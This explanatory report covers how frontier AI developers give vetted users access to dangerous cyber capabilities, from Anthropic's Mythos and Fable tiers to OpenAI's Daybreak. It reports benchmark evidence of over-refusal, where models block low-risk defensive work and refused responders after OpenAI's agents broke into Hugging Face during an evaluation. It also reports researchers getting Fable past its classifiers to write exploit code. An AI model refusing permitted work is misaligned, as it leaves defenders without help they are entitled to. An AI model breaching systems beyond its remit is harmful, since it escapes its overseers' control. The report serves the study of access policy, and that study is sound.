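# Vetted access to dangerous AI capabilities: a shared practice among frontier developers, and whether it tells them apart

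## Why developers offer one model at several levels of access

Developers that use vetted access offer everyone one version of an AI model, the *public tier*, and reserve certain abilities for a *vetted tier*, open only to people and organisations they have approved. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, use vetted access mostly for computer security and biology. Anthropic provides it through its Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed the earlier Project Glasswing in October 2026, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Google also has a programme. Often both tiers run the same model with different safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that stop or detect misuse.

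### The dual-use problem

Computer security depends on dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a company might hire a tester to break into its web server before a criminal does. The tester asks a model for a working exploit, a program that uses a publicly known flaw in the server to take control of it. A criminal who has found the same flaw in somebody else's server needs the same program and can ask for it in the same words. A rule based only on the text of the request would treat them the same way, so it would either fail the tester or help the criminal. The same ambiguity arises well before anyone asks for an exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the start of a repair or of an attack.

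Having users explain themselves in the prompt does not solve this, because a criminal can copy the explanation. Models also react to explanations inconsistently. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused defenders more often when they said they were authorized to do the task. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested several such explanations on 50 tasks. When the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of helping with safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of refusing risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%.

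The main experiment in that benchmark shows how coarsely public tiers separate low-risk requests from high-risk ones. It takes 430 known vulnerabilities and makes three requests about each: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit. Three security experts graded the risk of every proof of concept by how much work would remain to turn it into an attack, with less work meaning higher risk. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit, including the 157 proofs of concept that the experts had put in the two lowest risk grades. Claude Opus 4.8 helped with some proofs of concept, but it refused low-risk ones more often (93.0%) than high-risk ones (75.8%). The experts also found the grading difficult, and two of them grading the same item disagreed on whether it was safe or risky about one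 time in six.

Models that refuse to help defenders can hinder the response to an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Saebo and colleagues recount that frontier models then refused critical parts of the defensive work, and Hugging Face moved it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

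One response is to write better rules about the content of requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a request on its contribution to an attack, its risk, its technical complexity, its benefit to defence, and how often legitimate users make it, while ignoring stated intent. This would probably let through many of the 157 low-risk proofs of concept, but it would still treat everyone who sends the same request alike. A developer needs information from outside the conversation to tell a tester from a criminal, and vetting provides some of it.

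### The parts of a vetted tier

A vetted tier has six parts, and programmes differ on every one of them.

| Part | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | Whether individuals can apply, or only companies, public bodies or operators of critical infrastructure |
| What evidence it asks for | Proof of identity, an employer, a record of reporting flaws, a stated purpose, a legal declaration |
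| What it unlocks | Which requests now get an answer, and on which models |
| What stays forbidden | Acts that no approval covers, such as deploying malware |
| How it monitors use | What it logs, how long it keeps the logs and who reviews them |
| How it withdraws access | Expiry dates, renewed checks, closure of an account after misuse |

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still carries a plan from October 2024 in which vetting makes up for safeguards that the company relaxes. Under the plan, the company judges a partner on general trustworthiness and on the benefit of the intended use. But approval is tied to an account, so anyone who steals the account gets the approved access too. OpenAI therefore required hardware security keys on all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September 2026.

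Monitoring causes the most friction, because security firms handle clients' secrets and may want *zero data retention*, meaning the developer stores none of their requests or the model's answers. A developer that stores nothing has little to review when something goes wrong. Anthropic's programme requires retention, with a temporary exception for some organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

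Developers say the least in public about withdrawing access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations as the controls on access, but describes no procedure for withdrawing it.

### One request at three levels

An engineer who has patched a company website against a published flaw can test the patch directly by attacking the site. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes nearly this case, using a real flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building web pages. OpenAI chose the examples, so they illustrate what it intended but can't be used to estimate a success rate.

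In the public tier, the engineer asks for a proof of concept that includes the exploit. Either the system notifies the engineer that it has flagged the chat and refers them to the vetted programme, or the model declines and offers a version scanner, log searches and a write-up of the fix. With those, the engineer could check whether the site runs an affected version, but not whether an attack would succeed.

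In the defensive tier, the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The engineer can use these to rehearse the attack on a lab copy before and after patching. When next asked to run a harmless command on a live site at a given address, the model declined and offered a validation plan limited to systems the organisation owns.

The offensive tier uses GPT-5.5-Cyber, a *cyber-permissive model*, which means a variant trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI offers it only to vetted users. The model built the tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the local server, where it took control and read back the system's details. The request did not prove that the sender owned the live address. At this level, OpenAI relies on what it knows about the customer, the uses it has approved, and its ability to notice if the customer goes beyond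 them.

### Refusals, classifiers and fallbacks

The engineer met two obstacles in the public tier, and a developer has to remove each in a different way. The first is a *trained refusal*, which the developer creates by training the model to decline certain requests. This behavior is stored in the model's parameters, so every customer of that model gets it, and removing it means training another variant. The second is a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks the risky ones. Because it runs outside the model, the developer can set it strictly for one account and loosely for another. In Anthropic's 2024 design, one classifier updates its score while the model is still writing the answer, and slower ones examine the finished text later.

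The same flag can also trigger a *fallback*, a milder response in which the system passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Saebo and colleagues saw this with Claude Opus 5.5, where a flagged request went to Opus 5. They counted the fallback as a refusal, although a customer might still get a useful answer.

Of the 5,614 refusals the researchers recorded from closed models, 99.5% were classifier blocks or fallbacks. They ended each run as soon as the classifier acted, so this figure doesn't show how often the models would have refused without it. Every refusal by GPT-5.6 Sol in the benchmark came from the classifier. OpenAI ran its own test on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or gaining administrator rights, and Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the retrained variant, completed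 95.0%. For requests this aggressive, then, switching off the filter makes almost no difference unless the model is changed too. OpenAI says the filters do interfere with more ordinary defensive work, which is why its defensive tier removes them.

The timing of a block also matters, especially when a model works alone for hours. GPT-6 Astra was blocked immediately in 863 of 865 refusals. Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens (fragments of words) before it was blocked. In 12 of the runs that ended in refusal, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace.

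### From staged release to differential access

Developers were holding models back years before they offered different levels of access. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own account, describes how it published larger versions in turn after finding minimal evidence of misuse. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), releasing all four sizes took nine months. The same paper describes how such a plan can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Staging a release changes when people get a model, but everyone eventually gets the same one.

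In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for controlling use instead. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and limits what people can do with it. The argument rests on the claim that with practical knowledge, such as a weapon design or a piece of software, no partial disclosure gives users enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. GPT-2 does not count as structured access on this view, because the smaller versions were worse at everything and anyone who had them could modify them freely.

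A developer that hosts its model can apply two kinds of control. *Use controls* can be built into the software, such as trained refusals, or be procedural, such as vetting users or setting rules for them. *Modification and reproduction controls* keep users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane already mentioned giving different types of user different levels of access, and the option to revoke an ability that turns out to be unsafe.

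One objection is that tiered access gives power to developers, who also have a commercial interest. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further and proposes that regulating bodies run the tiers. This has mostly not happened, although Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the company's most permissive cyber tier.

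Structured access mainly aims to prevent harm. The June 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* focuses instead on using access to put defenders ahead of attackers, a strategy it calls differential access. It sets out three approaches, with stricter ones for models with greater cyber abilities.

| Approach | Suited to | How access works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, for instance those that open models already match | Open to all, possibly with published weights; early access, discounts or support for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
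| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk abilities | Identity checks and fine-grained controls, often in tiers that favour capable and important defenders | Slow and complicated to run; poorer organisations may fall behind |
| Deny by Default | The highest risks, such as giving small groups the skills of a nation-state | A few users under strict vetting and constant monitoring, or no direct access at all | Most defenders stay exposed to any adversary who builds or steals a similar model |

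Developers choose a level of access based on the model's abilities, their own goals, and the defenders who would use it. They consider whether a defender can use the model securely and how much society depends on that defender. A powerful model is of little use to a hospital if nobody there can operate it.

The paper sketches four schemes. In the first, many security suppliers to the energy sector get early access with light checks. In the second, a large number of authorised researchers can request exploits that a filter blocks for everybody else. In the third, a small coalition of "keystone defenders", such as makers of operating systems and security products, use strong models to find flaws before they release their software. In the fourth, the owner shares the model with almost no one, but attacks clients' systems at their request and tells them what it found.

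The second scheme is the closest to what developers now sell. In the paper's sample tiers, a middle group is allowed to develop proof-of-concept exploits but not to get detailed plans for attacking a specified target. OpenAI's defensive tier stopped the engineer at almost exactly the same point eleven months later. The paper also warns that a developer can win customers from its rivals by offering less monitoring.

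### Capability thresholds

How strict a developer needs to be depends on how dangerous the model is. Developers try to settle this in advance by defining *capability thresholds* in their safety frameworks. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer tests a model against the threshold and decides what protection it needs. A vetted tier then exempts some customers from part of that protection. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed.

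OpenAI's levels are High and, above it, Critical. It rates GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity because the model can find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a later model, Astra, over the Critical level, but accounts of the reason differ. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Astra reached critical hacking abilities in testing. The Next Web writes that OpenAI could not rule them out, which would mean that doubt alone was enough to delay the model.

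Anthropic's AI Safety Levels now denote sets of safeguards in force. The third level, ASL-3, includes classifiers and exemptions from them for trusted users. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists Anthropic's thresholds in a separate table. As of version 3.0, in February 2026, that table covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's cyber tiers are not tied to one, unlike OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

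## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it did not plan to release it to the public. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of companies and software foundations to find and fix flaws in their own products. Over the following months, Anthropic split the model into a public and a restricted version and rebuilt its vetting programme around the restricted one. By October an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply to use a successor of Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days.

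### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the decision on the grounds that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most expert humans. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not handle them safely, and it wanted the owners of widely used software to fix what they could first. It also lacked safeguards that it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model before using them on anything as capable as Mythos.

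The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. This arrangement is close to the "keystone defenders" scheme that *Asymmetry by Design* had outlined ten months earlier.

Anthropic had by then used the model for some weeks and reported thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that the maintainers had already fixed. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million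 times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let the company prove later what it knew and when, without revealing anything about the flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and the project now covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. New partners had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

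These totals count flaws found, not flaws repaired. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Some totals are also estimates. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them high or critical. The security company Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing the model as part of Glasswing. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity ratings varied by up to 30% between runs, and that checking the raw output was expensive.

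### How far ahead the model was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptional, so outside tests carry more weight than its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. The results show that the model could take over a small, weakly protected network once inside, but not how well it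 would do against a well-defended one.

The broadest review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on 11 June 2026. It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for a known flaw, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others relied on tests where both models were already near the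 maximum score. Defenders still had a head start of only months. On the central estimate, the trend would reach the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, which roughly fits Anthropic's forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising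 a known flaw is easier than finding it. Curl, a heavily audited code library, was probably the hardest test, since its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. The model found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. These improvements can still matter a great deal because they save human time, which has become the bottleneck.

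Anthropic's later testing gave a similar result. In one internal evaluation, a model must find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and start turning it into an exploit. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, which requires control over what the program does next, on 17 targets, and Opus 5 reached it on 4. If the gap between models is mainly in exploits, a developer gives up little protection by letting everyone search for flaws. Anthropic moved towards that position over the summer.

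### One model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released that model's successor in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners. A week earlier, when it expanded Glasswing, the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. It now judged Fable's safeguards strong enough, but conceded that it had made them stricter than ideal to release the model soon, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

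The restricted version could do a lot that the public one should not. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the vetted version, after the government approved this on 26 June, and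 Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding.

### What Fable's classifiers block

Fable and Mythos have identical parameters and differ only in the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's system card describes a two-stage check for cyber requests. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second classifier mostly on long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, because it considers them the most likely route to large-scale abuse.

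In July Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 should catch, in four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading security software, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
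| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic prohibits the first category, acts that help attackers far more than defenders, though it admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading detection. The second category covers the ordinary work of hired testers. A classifier can't distinguish this work from a criminal's, so Anthropic meant to open it only to vetted users.

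The large fraction of blocks in the third category is deliberate. The classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a *safety margin* and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably do no security work, so a security engineer would encounter the fallback far more often. The classifiers also cover chemistry, most of biology, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system.

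In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8 so consistently that the company puts Fable's performance at almost exactly that of the older model. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts, in a test setting without the browser's sandbox. Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131.

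Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, narrowed the blocks. The July list allowed requests to find flaws that other models could also find, but a classifier can't easily judge that from the request. Now anyone may ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, while the classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This reasoning is weaker for open-source software, whose code attackers can also read. The public tier still doesn't allow exploit development, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* confirms that requests for exploits and penetration tests still go to Opus models.

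Anthropic also expected Fable 5.1 to block harmless requests significantly less often than Fable 5 did at launch. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on a sample of purely defensive coding work, they blocked much less of it than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's.

Anthropic set this level of strictness at its own discretion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework sorts cyber risk into two tiers. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete a large operation. A model in the upper tier runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, though closer to the upper one than before, and added the extra blocks because of how well the model did in tests.

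### The three tiers of October

The Cyber Verification Program began as a way for blocked security professionals to get access. Anthropic announced it in a footnote to the Glasswing post. The program was free to join and, for its first months, offered a single level of access on Opus and Sonnet models. A company that wanted access to Mythos had to be in Glasswing.

In August the company began offering the model's capabilities without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and that a user who only receives a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Claude Security, a product for large business customers, therefore began running Mythos 5 in the background. It scans the customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested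 fixes, and a person has to approve every patch. Security vendors started building Mythos into their own tools in the same way.

Direct access remained narrow for a few more weeks. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic limited it to US companies and individuals, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026). On 6 October the company rebuilt the programme with three tiers, all including Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. In these rules, a red team attacks its own organisation, or a client, to test the defences, and an API key is the password a program uses to reach the model.

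| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection rules, assessing and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
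| Eligible applicants | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication; the same key rule; company accounts and devices; outbound network controls; background checks | All Red Team controls, single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection |
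| Approved users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but running late because of demand | None |

Much of the work that Defense Access covers, including incident response and the study of malware, was already listed as benign use in July. For that work, the tier mainly removes mistaken blocks. Red Team Access is the larger step because it allows users to develop exploits, the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest jump.

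The proof required at that step varies with the applicant. A security firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly recorded vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must document its company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Applicants Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and an applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues.

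Organisations themselves attest to the security controls, though Anthropic's software enforces some of them. A workspace in Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer accept long-lived API keys.

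Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and gives this as its reason for setting no target review time. In its rules, it does not name any agency or explain how it and the government divide the decision. The government had already been involved in deciding who got Mythos 5 through Glasswing. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, and many of them joined to scan and repair their own code, even though Anthropic describes the tier as being for attacking systemically important infrastructure. It advises most infrastructure operators to apply for Defense Access instead.

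In every tier, Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is shorter than July's prohibited category, which also included malware development and evading security software. Red teams do both when they imitate real attackers, and the tier descriptions do not make clear how much of this work Anthropic now permits. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so the restrictions on biology stay in place.

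### Data retention and work for customers

Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. It says it uses the data only for safety, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. The Cyber Verification Program requires retention on every model it covers, except for organisations that already hold an exemption for Fable or Mythos. These organisations may use the whole programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work.

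Anthropic's longer-term answer to this conflict is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it described in September as keeping data in cloud storage that the customer controls while still letting Anthropic detect misuse. The October rules treat the system as not yet generally available. Until it is, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can join only with an exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

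Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a second approval for each service or product, and Anthropic separates these by how close the client gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review everything the client receives.
- In a constrained product, clients use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only under Defense Access and with data retention.
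- Any other product, such as one that lets clients prompt the model, cannot yet get approval.

Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the programme. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

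## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals, and added more restricted levels as its models got better at hacking. Anthropic, by contrast, began with a closed group of companies and opened its programme to individuals later. Since August OpenAI's programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. By late November a researcher working alone could apply for Blue but not for Red, and Blue did not relax the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

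### From the February pilot to GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI launched the pilot on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was its most capable in security at the time. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It expected these safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work, so defenders could verify their identity to get around them. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI wanted defenders to have the technology first because it expected other providers, including some with open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon.

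OpenAI released its first cyber-permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It refused less than GPT-5.4 and could reverse-engineer compiled software, working out what a program does and whether it contains malware or flaws without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but limited the new model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that permissive models might have limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers who use them through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about who is using the model and why.

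In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a blog post named after OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the announcement as OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos and found it hard to follow. He explained the identity check more plainly than OpenAI had, writing that users submit a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processes.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test, because the training had mainly made it more permissive. OpenAI updated the model on 22 June and described the new version as its strongest yet for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known flaws. The update made vetting more important, because someone who misused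 the model would now also gain skill that the public model lacks, in addition to avoiding refusals.

### Two levers, and a test of willingness

On 10 August OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers. Blue removes the classifiers from a general model, which at that time was GPT-5.6 Sol. Red instead provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less. The training also aimed to make the model better at finding *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers do not know about, and at chaining several exploits together. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity, the same level as Sol.

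OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, also included the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

| Model and access | What OpenAI had changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public tier | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Classifiers removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Model trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Newer model, trained to refuse still less | 95.0% |

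Despite its name, the test measures how often a model responds to such a request, even if the exploit wouldn't work. The figure under Blue stays low because Sol is trained to refuse. In one published example, the user asked for a macOS tool that bypasses Keychain, the system's password store, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Sol refused in almost the same words with the classifiers on or off. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped.

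The test therefore reveals little about how useful Blue is for its intended work, such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thought Blue closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models in July.

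OpenAI's other results show that willingness and skill are separate. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, where an agent turns known vulnerabilities into working exploits. On the harder ExploitBench, which tests attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with more of its defences switched on, Sol under Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. With 600 turns the gap narrowed. Sol also did better at finding and reporting flaws in a code repository, which OpenAI puts down to the cyber model's shorter reports. (Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the new model won every test, but OpenAI's own account contradicts this.)

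Sol's success on ExploitBench also suggests that its trained refusals depend heavily on the kind of request. At the same level of access, it declined 98% of the advanced requests but developed browser exploits for the benchmark. Blue customers may therefore get more offensive help than the 2.0% implies, if the model accepts the task.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Three days before the two tiers opened, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next general model, had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. This supports The Next Web's account of the delay over Axios's.

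A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. While it investigated, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it did not restart the largest paused run until 28 August.

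On 1 September OpenAI confirmed what had until then been in doubt, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but those vulnerabilities may have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. On these, Astra took control far more often than Sol while writing much less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then used it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user administrator rights.

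The security company Irregular tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's finding of a large jump, although neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It was the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it put several of them on top of one another:

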